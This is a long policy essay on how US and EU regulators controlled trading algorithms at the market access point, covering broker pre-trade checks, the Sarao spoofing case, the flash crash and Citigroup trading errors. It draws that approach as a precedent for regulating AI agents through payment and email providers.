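# Algorithmic Trading Controls as a Precedent for Regulating AI Agents at Access Points

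## How trading programs reach a market and why regulators controlled that step

Algorithmic trading is the buying and selling of shares, futures and other financial instruments by computer programs that determine on their own whether to send an order, when, at what price or in what quantity. EU law defines it broadly. As Regulation Tomorrow (2026) summarises the definition, a program qualifies if it determines any aspect of an order beyond routing it to a venue or processing the trade afterwards. In *Testimony on U.S. Equity Market Structure*, Mary Schapiro (2010), then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, described how quickly share trading had been automated. A decade earlier, people had executed most of it by hand, on an exchange floor or over the telephone. By 2010, automated systems executed nearly all of it.

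Regulators in the United States and the EU put most of their controls on trading programs at the access point, where a program's orders enter the market, and made a licensed firm responsible for the orders that pass through it. They did not try to license the writing of the programs. AI agents, programs that use a language model to act with little human supervision, now pose a similar problem on websites, payment systems and other networks, and the trading rules are a worked example of one response.

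### The path of an order

Suppose a hedge fund's program generates an order to buy 300 shares at $20. The fund cannot deliver that order to a stock exchange by itself. US law requires an exchange to refuse membership to any firm that is not a registered broker-dealer, meaning a firm registered to trade securities for customers or for itself (quoted in the release adopting the market access rule, SEC 2010). So the fund sends the order to a broker-dealer, whose computers forward it to the exchange under the firm's market participant identifier. The exchange assigns this code to the firm, and the SEC (2010) compared it to a "special pass" when announcing the rule. The exchange accepts the order because the code belongs to a member, enters it in the order book (the list of standing offers to buy and sell) and matches it with a seller if there is one. In 2010 the fastest exchanges could accept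 an order, execute it and reply in less than a thousandth of a second.

A broker-dealer can also lend its identifier to the customer. EU law calls this direct electronic access, and the glossary entry *direct electronic access* from the FCA, the UK regulator, gives its two forms. With direct market access, the customer's orders travel through the broker's systems to the trading venue. With sponsored access, they go straight to the venue without passing through the broker's systems. Naked access is sponsored access without any checks on orders before they reach the venue.

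Sponsored access is not always naked. In the EU, according to Reed Smith's *What is DEA?* (2016), the venue runs its own checks on sponsored orders and must approve each arrangement separately. An ordinary online brokerage account falls outside the category because the broker handles the order once the customer enters it, and the customer cannot control the exact fraction of a second at which it arrives.

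Customers borrowed an identifier largely to save that fraction of a second, but also to keep their strategies confidential and pay less in commissions and fees. Brokers gained too, because exchanges gave volume discounts and a broker could pool many customers' orders under one identifier to reach a cheaper tier. The broker-dealer was already legally responsible for everything sent under its identifier, by whatever route, but under naked access it might never see those orders and had no means of stopping them. When the SEC (2010) first proposed its rule, it also pointed out that the laws and exchange rules governing broker-dealers did not apply to customers who were not broker-dealers themselves.

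### Why the program is a poor target

A trading algorithm is text that one person can write and anyone can copy for free, and it runs as well on a home computer as at a bank. To enforce a law requiring permission to write one, regulators would have to find the authors. Orders are much easier to find because each must reach a known venue under a known firm's identifying code. An order also does not move prices or bind anyone until the venue accepts it.

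The case of Navinder Singh Sarao, a futures trader who worked from his home in the United Kingdom, shows how little it can take to make a trading algorithm. In *United States of America v. Navinder Singh Sarao*, FBI agent Gregory LaBerta (2015) reconstructed the steps from emails. In June 2009 Sarao told his broker that he wanted a technician to add a function to his trading software that would cancel an order whenever the market came close to it. His software supplier already sold an automated trading tool that ran on spreadsheet commands and was advertised to people who could not program. By mid-July Sarao wrote that the formula "the guy set up" had already been a good help. In November he asked for the code so he could make new versions himself.

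Sarao's program placed very large sell orders a few price steps above the best offer and kept shifting them as the market moved, so that nobody could trade against them. Other traders saw what looked like heavy supply, and the price tended to fall. This practice is called spoofing. When exchanges asked about his cancellations, Sarao denied using a program. He told Eurex, a German exchange, that he entered and deleted every order by hand, and in 2014 he told the UK regulator that he was an "old school point and click" trader. To enforce a rule against writing such programs, regulators would have had to find a spreadsheet formula in a private house.

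Sarao's broker could see more. In March 2010 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where he did much of his trading, told the broker about a burst of 1,613 rejection messages. An employee in the broker's compliance department investigated and could see which program Sarao was using and that it was deleting orders rapidly. LaBerta's account was sworn to support charges, so it gives one side. But Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and in a parallel civil case he admitted the allegations of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator.

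The same episode also shows the limits of relying on access. The broker told Sarao that his conduct was not allowed, and Sarao apologised for the inconvenience, but the spoofing went on for at least four more years. Seeing a program from the access point achieves little unless the firm there has a duty to act and a reason to fear not acting. The pattern of moving and cancelling orders revealed Sarao's spoofing. Inspecting the orders one at a time would not have settled the matter, since any one of them could pass for an honest offer to sell.

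The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports that on a single day, Sarao's layering program modified its orders more than 81,000 times, and only 81 contracts resulted in trades. Because the orders did their damage while they stood in the order book, a control applied only to completed trades would have missed almost all of this activity.

### From naked access to the SEC rule

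Naked access, which let orders reach the market without anyone screening them, grew fast. The consultancy Aite Group estimated that it accounted for 9 percent of US share trading in 2005 and 38 percent in 2009, figures that Crossing Wall Street's *"Naked Access" now 38% of U.S. Trading* (2009) took from Reuters. These figures are rough, and one brokerage that wrote to the SEC cited estimates ranging from 10 to 38 percent.

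Trading errors were already common. On 30 September 2008, erroneous orders from a single market participant drove Google's shares down by as much as 93 percent. A year later, the brokerage Southwest Securities announced a quarterly loss of $6.3 million after a firm trading through it far exceeded its credit limit. Errors could be much larger, and reviewing reports afterward could not prevent them. In the SEC's example, a program that can send 1,000 orders a second malfunctions and repeats an order for 300 shares at $20. If its owner needs two minutes to notice, it will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

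Identifying the trader responsible afterwards was also slow. Schapiro told the Senate that investigators had to trace orders back through several layers of intermediaries and work through each layer's data by hand before they could request the next layer's.

On 13 January 2010 the SEC proposed to end naked access, in which customers send orders to a market without their broker checking them first. SEC chair Mary Schapiro compared the practice to giving car keys to a friend without a licence and letting him drive alone. The agency had learned that some brokers relied only on customers' assurances that they had controls in place. The proposal would require every broker-dealer with market access to run automatic checks on orders before they reached a venue, and to keep those checks under its own control.

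The flash crash happened on 6 May 2010, while the SEC was still considering the proposal. The main US share indexes fell more than 5 percent in about five minutes, then recovered almost all of that loss within a few more minutes. About 326 securities lost over 60 percent of their value, some shares traded for a penny or less, and the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

That autumn, SEC and CFTC staff published their explanation of the flash crash. As CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) summarised it in *Crash Cart*, the market was already nervous about European debt when one institution set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth over $4 billion. The contracts were E-Minis, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The TRADE's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun* reports that the program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute,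 regardless of price or time. Within the previous year, the same fund had made a sale of similar size with a program that took both into account. High-frequency traders and others bought the first contracts. Volume rose, and the program sold more in response, CNN Money (2010) reported. Traders who profit from price gaps between markets spread the fall from futures to shares. The fall ended only after the CME paused E-Mini trading for five seconds.

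Not everyone accepts this account. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) reports an analysis by the data firm Nanex, which found that the fund made most of its trades after the market had hit bottom and begun to recover. Other researchers have blamed high-speed traders' tendency to withdraw when they suspect that the other side is better informed. Sarao was also active that day, and his orders made up between 20 and 29 percent of all E-Mini sell orders on the CME's book until he cancelled them a few minutes before the steepest part of the fall. The court order against him found that he had contributed to the imbalance.

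Naked access is not the cause of the crash in any of these accounts. The SEC cited the crash in its final rule only to show how quickly prices can move. Checks on individual orders would probably have let the fund's selling through, because the program was following its owner's instructions. Regulators responded directly to the crash with circuit breakers, which pause trading in a single stock after a sharp price move. The SEC had proposed the access rule four months before the crash, in response to naked access and the errors of 2008 and 2009, and the crash made the proposal more urgent.

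The SEC unanimously adopted Rule 15c3-5 on 3 November 2010, much as proposed. Nearly all of the 47 comment letters it had received supported the rule's aim. Broker-dealers had until July 2011 to comply. The rule left legal responsibility unchanged, but broker-dealers now had to be able to refuse an order, whether a customer's or their own, before it reached the market.

### The European rules

The EU followed with a broader law, the 2014 securities trading directive MiFID II, which has applied since 2018. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016), a technical standard known as RTS 6, details the duties of firms that use trading algorithms or give others access. A firm that provides direct electronic access remains responsible for the trading its clients do under its trading code. It must meet the standard even if it runs no algorithms itself,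 because its clients may.

RTS 6 does cover part of a program's development, because it requires firms to test their algorithms before use. But it applies only to firms that already hold a licence, and it places the duty on whoever uses the program. An investment firm has to understand and answer for an algorithm whether it wrote the code, bought it or developed it with a client. This has become more important because, as CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* notes, firms outside the regulators' reach increasingly develop and sell trading algorithms for regulated firms to run.

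There is dispute over how well a framework of this age suits newer programs. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, issued guidance in February 2026 because national supervisors had diverged on pre-trade controls, testing and outsourcing. ESMA (2026) also addressed AI, citing its extended use in trading. The legal scholar Alessio Azzutti argues in *The Hare-Tortoise Race in Law & Technology* that financial regulation has consistently trailed trading technology and that the gap is now at its widest. He finds the EU's AI Act more detailed than MiFID II on risk management, data and human oversight. But access controls may age better than the rest of the framework, because a limit on order size works the same way whether a spreadsheet formula or a neural network produced the order.

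### The same question for AI agents

An AI agent is software built on a language model that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, with little or no human approval of each step. The program that turns a model into an agent can be a few lines long. It gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or an email account, then runs whichever tool the model selects, returns the result, and repeats until the model signals that the task is done. Anyone who can write or copy that loop can leave an agent running unattended, so a ban on building agents would face the same difficulty as a ban on writing formulas like Sarao's.

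Regulators might be able to control AI agents by controlling their access. When an agent trades shares, its orders go through a broker-dealer like anyone else's, and the existing rules apply. But most of what agents do happens in open digital environments, such as the web or email, which anyone can join without approval from a central body. Some firms in these environments can still refuse a program something it needs. A payment company can decline a transfer, and an email provider can close an account. Here, an access provider means a firm of this kind that the law can also hold responsible for what it lets through.

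Access may be harder to control for AI agents than it was for trading programs. Only members could send orders to an exchange, and every member held a licence that it could lose. An order also includes a price and a quantity, which a computer can compare with a limit in microseconds. An email has neither, and an agent that one provider turns away can often try another.

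## Choosing who answers for a program

Before a regulator can put a check at an access point, it has to decide who will answer when a program does damage. For a trading program, the candidates are the person who wrote it, the firm that owns and runs it, the venue that accepts its orders, and the broker whose identifier those orders carry. Regulators have tried all four, and for US shares the SEC settled on the broker.

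### The author

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that oversees US broker-dealers under the SEC's supervision, has come closest to regulating the people who write trading programs. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 16-21* (2016) announced that certain staff who design, develop or significantly modify trading algorithms would have to register as Securities Traders from 30 January 2017. The National Law Review reported that these staff, and whoever supervises their work day to day, must pass the Series 57 exam to register. In its proposal, which the SEC published, FINRA reasoned that its members now used such algorithms so widely that the programs played a significant role in the market.

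The rule covers only people "primarily responsible" for the work. According to The Hedge Fund Journal, FINRA did not intend to register every employee who works on an algorithm. The rule also covers only people who work for FINRA's member firms, so FINRA can reach an algorithm's author only through an employer that could lose its licence. According to the National Law Review, if an outside developer alone designs an algorithm, the firm using it need not register anyone for the design, but an employee who later modifies it significantly must be a registered trader. The rule would not have covered Sarao or the supplier of his software.

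The CFTC went further. Its 2015 proposal, Regulation Automated Trading ("Regulation AT"), would have required trading firms to preserve their algorithms' source code and give it to the agency on request, without a subpoena (a formal legal demand that the recipient can contest in court). The wider proposal would also have required some firms that traded only their own money to register with the CFTC, and the trading firm, the futures broker and the exchange to each run pre-trade controls.

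The commissioners had issued the proposal unanimously, but the industry disliked nearly all of it. According to its withdrawal notice in the Federal Register (2020), the CFTC received 54 comment letters, with objections to the three layers of controls, the registration of trading firms, the access to source code and the uniform, detailed rules. The agency held a public roundtable in June 2016 and reopened the comment period, receiving 19 more letters that all expressed concern. That November it cut the three layers to two, so that either the trading firm or its broker would run controls alongside the exchange, and it modified the source code provisions. It then received another 27 letters, and commenters still found the rules too prescriptive and the benefits too small for the cost.

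In June 2020 the commission voted 3–2 to withdraw Regulation AT, according to *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020) by FIA, the futures industry's trade association. It also decided not to pursue any proposal requiring firms to hand over source code without a subpoena. Commissioner Brian Quintenz called the original demand for source code "likely unconstitutional". Dan Berkovitz, who voted against the withdrawal, conceded that parts of the plan "may have been a bridge too far" but thought the rest was worth keeping.

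Even with the code, the CFTC might have learned little from it before an incident. In the official account of the flash crash, much of the danger came from how other traders' programs reacted to one fund's selling. Nobody could have found those reactions in the fund's source code. Code is more useful after an incident, when investigators want to know what a trader intended and can seek a subpoena.

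### The owner

Germany regulated the owners of trading programs through its High-Frequency Trading Act, which took effect in May 2013. The Act required firms that traded at high speed for their own account on German venues to hold a licence from BaFin, the national financial regulator, even if they had no customers. It covered both members of a venue and firms that traded through a member's access. MiFID II later did something similar across the EU by denying high-frequency traders an exemption that it gives to many other firms trading only their own money.

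There is a good case for making the owner answer for a program, because the owner knows what it is supposed to do, can test it and switch it off, and keeps the profits. But a licensing law must define which firms it covers, and Germany's law defined them by their fast connections, automated decisions and high volume of messages. A test of speed and message volume would probably have missed the fund at the centre of the flash crash, which was making one very large sale. A licence also does not stop a bad order. Knight Capital was a registered broker-dealer when a coding error cost it more than $460 million in 2012.

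The registration part of Regulation AT was the American version of this idea, and the CFTC rejected it along with the demand for code. Heath Tarbert, then the agency's chair, objected that Regulation AT assumed that automated trading was inherently riskier than other electronic trading. The firms that would have had to register held no customer funds and did not handle customers' orders. The commission then ruled out proposals that would require more classes of market participants to register.

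### The venue

On the day it withdrew Regulation AT, the CFTC proposed principles that would put new duties on the futures exchanges instead. Each exchange would have to set rules for its traders aimed at preventing, detecting and mitigating disruptions from electronic trading, apply pre-trade controls to every electronic order, and tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. The CFTC (2021) later listed Regulation AT as superseded by these principles.

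Tarbert argued that exchanges understood the risks better than the regulator did and could update their controls as technology changed, whereas Regulation AT would have frozen a list of controls drawn up in 2015. Rostin Behnam, who dissented, complained that the new principles were "all of three sentences long" and required nothing exchanges were not already doing. He pointed to autumn 2019, when trading in Eurodollar futures (contracts on dollar interest rates) began to generate about ten times the usual volume of data. The exchange raised its penalties for excessive messages and started cutting off repeat offenders. Behnam thought a CFTC rule requiring message limits could have prevented the episode. Tarbert's side could reply that the exchange fixed the problem without being told to, though only after the surge.

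Stock-market commenters had made a similar argument to the SEC in 2010. They argued that every order must reach the venue, so a check there would treat all orders on that venue alike. The venue also knows its own rules on trading halts and special order types. Some added that it would be fairer to spread the burden among everyone who profits from trading.

The SEC agreed that venues' controls were useful but made brokers responsible "in the first instance". Brokers could use a venue's tools as part of their own system, and venues could add their own checks. An exchange sees only the orders it receives, which is one reason to prefer the broker. A customer that has far exceeded its credit across five exchanges can look safe to each of them, but the broker that sent all the orders can add them up. The New York Stock Exchange also wanted the broker providing access to stay responsible, even where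 the customer was another broker. It told the SEC that an exchange has to hold a specific party responsible for each order, and that investigating whom the member was acting for every time would be impractical.

### What the broker must do

Rule 15c3-5 builds on the responsibility that brokers already had for all trading under their identifiers. It covers direct electronic access, orders from customers using a broker's ordinary service, and orders from the broker's own trading desk. Some commenters wanted the rule to cover only naked access because they thought the danger lay there. The SEC refused because a broker's own program can also malfunction.

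To manage that responsibility, the broker must maintain a documented system of checks that limits its financial exposure and keeps its trading within the rules. The system must be "reasonably designed", but it does not have to stop every bad order. The SEC left the details open and expected a broker with retail customers to build a different system from one that serves high-speed traders.

The checks must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The broker's staff must be able to watch them working in real time, and only the broker may decide to change them, so a customer about to hit its credit limit cannot raise it. The broker may buy the software from another company and leave it running on that company's premises. The supplier may change a setting if the broker has specifically told it to. But the supplier must be independent of the customer, and the SEC said it would judge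 independence by the substance of the relationship. A customer may run stricter checks of its own, but the broker cannot rely on them.

Several commenters thought this went too far. One argued that a customer's technology could be just as effective, and that banning it might give the broker's own traders a speed advantage over its customers. Another warned that the extra delay "could destroy the business model" of some arrangements. The SEC accepted that some customers had sophisticated systems but did not want them to "police themselves".

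Brokers have had trouble keeping control in practice. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a summary of its examiners' findings, describes firms that let a venue set their financial limits without their involvement, and firms that relied on vendors' tools without understanding how they worked. Such a firm is still legally responsible for its checks, even though the venue or vendor is making the decisions.

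The SEC allowed one narrow exception for brokers that trade through other brokers. Suppose a small broker that is not a member of an exchange sends its customers' orders through a larger broker. The larger broker may see only a single pooled account. Unlike the small broker, it then cannot tell whether a customer is on both sides of a trade, buying from itself to create a false impression of activity.

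In that situation the larger broker, which provides the access, may hand over specific regulatory checks by written contract. The other firm must be a registered broker-dealer with better access to the final customer and that customer's trading information. It can take on checks such as surveillance for manipulation and insider trading, and blocks on securities that the customer may not trade. The larger broker keeps the credit limits and the checks for erroneous orders. It must also investigate the other firm's ability beforehand, pass on reports of completed trades immediately and keep reviewing how well the arrangement works. It cannot rely on a signed assurance alone, and it is still responsible if the other firm fails.

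The broker's chief executive, or an equivalent officer, must certify each year that the checks comply with the rule and that the firm has carried out its regular review of them. Commenters called this costly and suggested that a chief risk officer, a chief compliance officer or an outside firm certify instead. The SEC insisted on the chief executive because it wanted the most senior management to take charge. The certificate is reliable only if the review is sound, and FINRA has found firms that kept no list of the systems and limits they had reviewed.

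### The side entrance

As first drafted, the rule would have let some traders bypass brokers. Shares also trade on alternative trading systems, private markets that match buyers and sellers but are not exchanges. Unlike exchanges, they may accept subscribers that are not broker-dealers. A hedge fund could therefore have subscribed to one and sent its orders there directly, with no broker required to check them.

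The gap came from the draft's definition of market access, which covered only broker-dealers that had access "as a result of being a member or subscriber". The hedge fund was a subscriber but not a broker-dealer. The system's operator was a broker-dealer, but it had access because it ran the market, so the draft did not cover it either.

Nine commenters responded when the SEC asked about the gap, and none defended leaving it open. One suggested requiring every subscriber to become a broker-dealer. Another wanted to apply the rule to subscribers directly, and a third wanted the broker that settles their trades to be responsible. The other six preferred the venue's operator, and the SEC agreed. The final rule requires an operator to check the orders of any subscriber that is not a broker-dealer. For these orders, the venue and the responsible broker are the same firm, so the SEC could close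 the gap without licensing anyone new.

### Testing the broker against Kraakman's conditions

Legal scholars call a party in the broker's position a gatekeeper. Reinier Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) defined gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with wrongdoers. Kraakman had lawyers and accountants in mind, and he set out four conditions for imposing this liability. Jonathan Zittrain's *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (2006) found that many internet disputes fit the same framework, so the conditions are not limited to finance.

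Kraakman starts with serious misconduct that practicable penalties cannot deter, a condition that trading programs meet. Huang's dissertation on gatekeepers explains that fines deter poorly when the offender could never pay them. A trading program can lose far more money than its owner has. "Misconduct" describes spoofing better than malfunctions, which nobody intends, but the argument about unpayable fines applies to both because an owner with little to lose has less reason to test a program carefully.

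Liability is also pointless if gatekeepers already have enough reason to act. Brokers had some reason, because they bear the immediate financial risk of a customer's orders, and the SEC expected many of them to satisfy much of the rule with checks they already ran. Quintenz argued more broadly in 2020 that self-interest was already dealing with many, if not all, of the risks of electronic trading. The growth of naked access is strong evidence against relying on share brokers' self-interest, since the firms that offered it were themselves exposed to the losses. A broker has reason to weigh its own losses against its fees, but much less reason to consider the harm that a burst of bad orders does to other traders.

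The next condition is that the gatekeeper must be both able and willing to prevent misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer prefers and whatever alternatives the market offers. The broker does well on ability. Nobody can trade on an exchange except through a member, and the SEC has barred brokers from letting customers bypass their risk controls. A customer that one broker turns away can try another, but every broker has to meet the same minimum requirements.

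Gatekeepers' willingness to monitor their clients is more doubtful. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, lists their financial dependence on those clients among the well-known flaws of this kind of liability. Sarao's broker, for example, kept taking his orders after warning him. Huang adds that wrongdoers shop around among competing gatekeepers. A standard as flexible as "reasonably designed" leaves some room for that. The chief executive's certificate and the ban on customer-built checks help counter the incentive to go easy on a valuable client, but neither removes it.

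Finally, the law must be able to induce the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost. Whether it can depends on the kind of misconduct. Zittrain describes Kraakman's distinction between bouncers, who turn people away on simple grounds, and chaperones, who have long, close relationships with clients and make subtler judgments about what a client is doing. A broker makes an excellent bouncer, because a computer can compare an order's size with a limit at almost no cost. Detecting spoofing is a chaperone's work, since someone has to study a pattern of orders and infer what the trader meant by it. Brokers can do this, but less reliably and at greater cost.

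Kraakman also counted the burden on innocent third parties. Customers whose programs never misfire still have to wait for the checks and help pay for them. Huang cites the legal scholar Assaf Hamdani's warning that gatekeepers who cannot tell good clients from bad will charge everyone more and drive the good ones away. Some gatekeepers go further and refuse whole groups of customers. Huang's example is banks that pulled out of Caribbean countries because they feared liability for money laundering. This danger is smaller with brokers because they can refuse a single order and keep the customer.

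### Answering for someone else's program

An obvious objection to the rule is that it puts the duty on a firm that may not have written the program or seen its code, and may not know what it is for. One commenter told the SEC that a broker providing access to another broker could not be expected to supervise the second broker's customers, because it did not know who they were.

There is a good case for holding the broker responsible for most errors. The rule requires the broker to refuse orders that are too large, too far from the market price or beyond the customer's credit, which it can do without reading the customer's program or vouching for it. The broker also chose the customer, sold it the access and can recover the cost of the checks through its fees. The program's owner remains liable for its own conduct, as Sarao's guilty plea shows. The case is weaker for manipulation, because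 the purpose of the orders matters and the customer knows far more about that than the broker does. The SEC partly acknowledged this when it let brokers hand surveillance to another firm closer to the customer.

Berkovitz instead argued that an effective system needs controls at several stages of an order, including at the firm where it originates. More checks would catch more errors if each firm did its share. But Tuch notes that several gatekeepers on the same transaction can leave gaps as well as overlaps, and in work that Huang cites, Tuch also found that gatekeepers who share liability are tempted to rely on one another's efforts. The SEC avoided that problem by making one broker responsible for each order's checks. Customers and venues may add their own checks, but these do not relieve the broker of responsibility.

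## Checking each order before it reaches the market

Rule 15c3-5 lists the checks a broker-dealer must run on orders it sends to a market. Some limit how much money an error can cost, and others stop people from trading what they are not allowed to trade. The SEC called the financial checks a baseline that brokers could exceed. It put no figures in the rule, so each broker chooses its own limits.

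The checks cover orders that a person types as well as orders from a program. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that the checks also cover the quotes of market makers, firms that continuously offer both to buy and to sell. A computer has to check any order that enters an electronic system. A broker may check an order by hand only if people handle it by hand throughout, for instance by taking it over the telephone, writing it on a paper ticket and trading it on an exchange floor.

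### Credit and capital limits

A broker must set a credit threshold for each customer and a capital threshold for its own trading. Before an order goes out, the broker's computer adds the order to the existing total and rejects it if the new total exceeds the threshold. Where it makes sense, the broker should also set narrower limits, for example on one industry or one company's shares.

The SEC requires brokers to count orders toward the total when they are sent, not only once they trade as one commenter wanted, because a fast program can build up a large exposure quickly. But some traders send many orders and expect only a few to trade, so counting every order in full would greatly overstate their risk. The SEC therefore lets a broker discount orders that have not yet traded, using a model of how likely they are to trade, as long as the broker keeps checking the model's accuracy.

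That discount makes the limit weaker in a malfunction. Suppose one in ten of a customer's orders normally trades, so the broker counts each order at a tenth of its value. If a fault causes every order to trade, a $10 million limit will let through $100 million in trades.

A broker can also divide a customer's limit among trading venues. In the SEC's example, a customer with a $1 million limit and access to five venues gets $200,000 at each. If the customer uses less at one venue, the broker may not raise the limit at another to compensate. This is safe and simple, but it can block a customer's orders at one venue when the customer has used only a fifth of the total limit.

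### Price, size and duplicate checks

The broker must also reject orders that look like mistakes, either individually or over a short period. A size check compares an order with a maximum, and a price check compares it with the current market price. The SEC gave the example of a person who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but types 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so a price check would catch the mistake but a limit on order value would not.

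Duplicate orders are harder to identify because many legitimate programs send the same order repeatedly. Commenters worried that brokers would reject orders that only looked like duplicates. The SEC kept the requirement but told brokers to consider the type of customer and its past trading.

A missing duplicate check can matter a great deal. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of UK banks and large investment firms, describes a case in its *Final Notice* (2024) to Citigroup's London broker-dealer. In January 2021 the firm's staff asked technicians to switch off some checks that another system was already performing. Because of a software bug, this also switched off the duplicate, price and volume checks on the small orders that the firm's software creates by splitting a large one.

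That May, a client's order for one company's shares caused the software to generate about 600 orders a second. The firm's monitoring staff did not notice, because their alerts depended on the check that was off. An exchange spotted the abnormal pattern at 14:27. Technicians stopped the software by 14:45, after the firm had generated 1,066,493 orders.

### Permissions and trade reports

The US rule also requires the broker's system to block any order that would break a rule in force when it is entered, such as a trading halt. The system must also block orders for securities that the broker or the customer may not trade. For instance, if a broker is not qualified to trade options, its system must automatically reject options orders.

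Only people and accounts that the broker has approved may use its trading systems. The SEC expects brokers to vet these users, verify their identities and keep the equipment physically secure.

The last item on the list applies after a trade. The broker's surveillance staff must immediately receive a report of every trade made through the broker's market access, and the SEC expects the broker to know which customer made it. The reports help staff calculate the broker's exposure more reliably and investigate suspicious trading, though the investigation need not be immediate.

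### The European limits

The EU standard, RTS 6, is more specific. Its published text, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), requires five automatic limits in Article 15. A price collar blocks orders outside a set price range. A maximum order value caps the money in one order, and a maximum order volume caps the number of shares or contracts. A message limit caps how many new orders, changes and cancellations a firm can send. A throttle disables the system after a trading strategy has run a set number of times, until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

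Much as in the United States, firms must also set credit limits and block traders from instruments they have no permission to trade. The US rule does not mention message limits, but FINRA has criticised brokers for failing to add up a customer's messages across venues.

The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, expects firms to apply all five limits to every instrument their algorithms trade. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) allows a firm to leave out a limit if it is irrelevant or another check does the same job, but the firm must justify the omission in its annual self-assessment.

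### A thousand orders a second

A broker needs several kinds of limit, as the SEC's example of a malfunctioning program shows. The program sends 1,000 orders a second, which add up to $720 million in two minutes. Each order is for 300 shares at $20, or only $6,000, and the price is normal if the shares are trading at about $20. A broker that checked orders only one at a time would let all 120,000 through.

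Suppose the broker has also set a cumulative limit of $10 million. The first 1,666 orders come to $9,996,000. The next one, sent less than two seconds after the program started, would exceed the limit, so the broker's computer rejects it and every order after it.

The table applies various illustrative limits to the same program over two minutes. The last row assumes that the strategy sends one order each time it runs.

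| Check | Limit | Orders that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a single order | $1 million | 120,000, worth $720 million |
| Price | Within 5 percent of a $20 quote | 120,000, worth $720 million |
| Message rate | 500 a second | 60,000, worth $360 million |
| Cumulative value | $10 million | 1,666, worth just under $10 million |
| Repeated runs of a strategy | 100 | 100, worth $600,000 |

The message limit only halves the damage because it slows the program without stopping it. The throttle acts fastest here, within a tenth of a second, but it could also stop a healthy program that trades all day, since such a program might run 100 times before noon. A cumulative limit takes longer to act, but it also works when a fault produces orders that differ in size, price and security. It would be equally useful against an AI agent that made thousands of small payments.

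A cumulative limit cannot replace checks on single orders. A customer who has not yet traded that day could send one order for $9 million at ten times the market price and stay within a $10 million limit.

### Choosing the limits

A limit should be higher than anything the customer normally needs and low enough to prevent serious harm. The SEC expects a broker to look into the customer's business, finances and trading patterns, record its reasons for the limit, and adjust the limit as circumstances change. SEC staff later added that a broker should be ready to show how the limit meaningfully restricts the broker's exposure. In the EU, ESMA wants trading, risk management and compliance staff to set limits together, so that limits are not based only on traders' needs.

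A fixed limit on order size rarely suits every security. An order for 100,000 shares may be trivial for a large company's stock but equal several days' trading in a small company's. FINRA therefore recommends measures such as an order's size relative to the security's average daily volume, the number of shares normally traded in a day.

FINRA's 2026 summary of its examiners' findings describes several ways limits fail. Some brokers set them too high for their business. Others left certain types of order out of their price checks, including aggressively priced orders, which are among those that most need checking.

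Some brokers ran several control systems and never added up the results. If five systems each allow a customer $10 million, a program that sends orders through all five can reach nearly $50 million. The SEC's staff warned in 2014 that brokers must coordinate such systems. The staff also warned brokers not to rely on a supplier's assurances about its tools, even if the supplier was an exchange. FINRA still finds firms that do not vet these tools properly.

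Firms also need to control changes to their limits. FINRA found that some firms lacked adequate procedures for approving changes during the day or for reversing temporary increases. At Citigroup's London firm, traders changed the maximum size in an electronic quoting system about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021, according to the PRA. None of the changes had the committee approval that the firm's policy required, and the traders did not know they needed it. Only 31 of the changes were increases, but the committee had no chance to question any of them.

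Rejecting an order can itself cause harm, so tighter limits are not always safer. In May 2018 a client wanted Citigroup to buy and sell 3,516,027 shares of one company at the closing price, so that the client could move its holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff saw the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent the first part, for 2 million shares, with no price limit. They did not see the rejected sale until after the closing auction. With no matching sale, the purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

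### Hard blocks and soft blocks

When an order exceeds a limit, the firm's system can stop it with a hard block, which the trader cannot override, or display a warning, called a soft block, and let the trader decide whether to proceed.

Soft blocks suit orders that are unusual but may be right, such as a large sale that a client did request, but they depend on the trader paying attention. Hard blocks do not, but one tight enough to catch every error will also stop some good orders. A firm can use both, with the soft block set at a lower level than the hard block. Citigroup's London firm used both in 2022, but it lacked the hard block that mattered most.

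### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a trader at the firm meant to sell $58 million of European shares and instead created a basket of orders worth $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's notice describe what happened.

The trader's desk sold clients products that tracked share indexes and reduced the firm's risk by trading the underlying shares. That morning, the firm received a request to sell futures on a world share index, and the trader set out to hedge part of the European exposure. A spreadsheet tool for building baskets was unavailable, so the trader entered the basket directly in the firm's order management system. The system had separate fields for the basket's value in dollars and the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field, and each unit was worth more than $7,600.

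One number on the screen should have exposed the mistake, since it normally showed the number of units multiplied by the previous day's index price. But the data feed for that price was down, and the software used −1 instead. The screen showed −58,000,000, which looked right to someone expecting to sell $58 million. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader checked only this one. FINRA recommends having a substitute ready for missing data, such as the last trade or the previous day's closing price, which would have helped here.

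At 08:56 a window opened with 711 warnings, and only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA counted 65 hard blocks among them, and the rest were soft warnings. The basket had exceeded a soft limit of $100 million on its total value, but because the price was missing, the system warned only that it could not find the total, and this warning was at the bottom of the list. The trader could cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and overrode them without reading the whole list.

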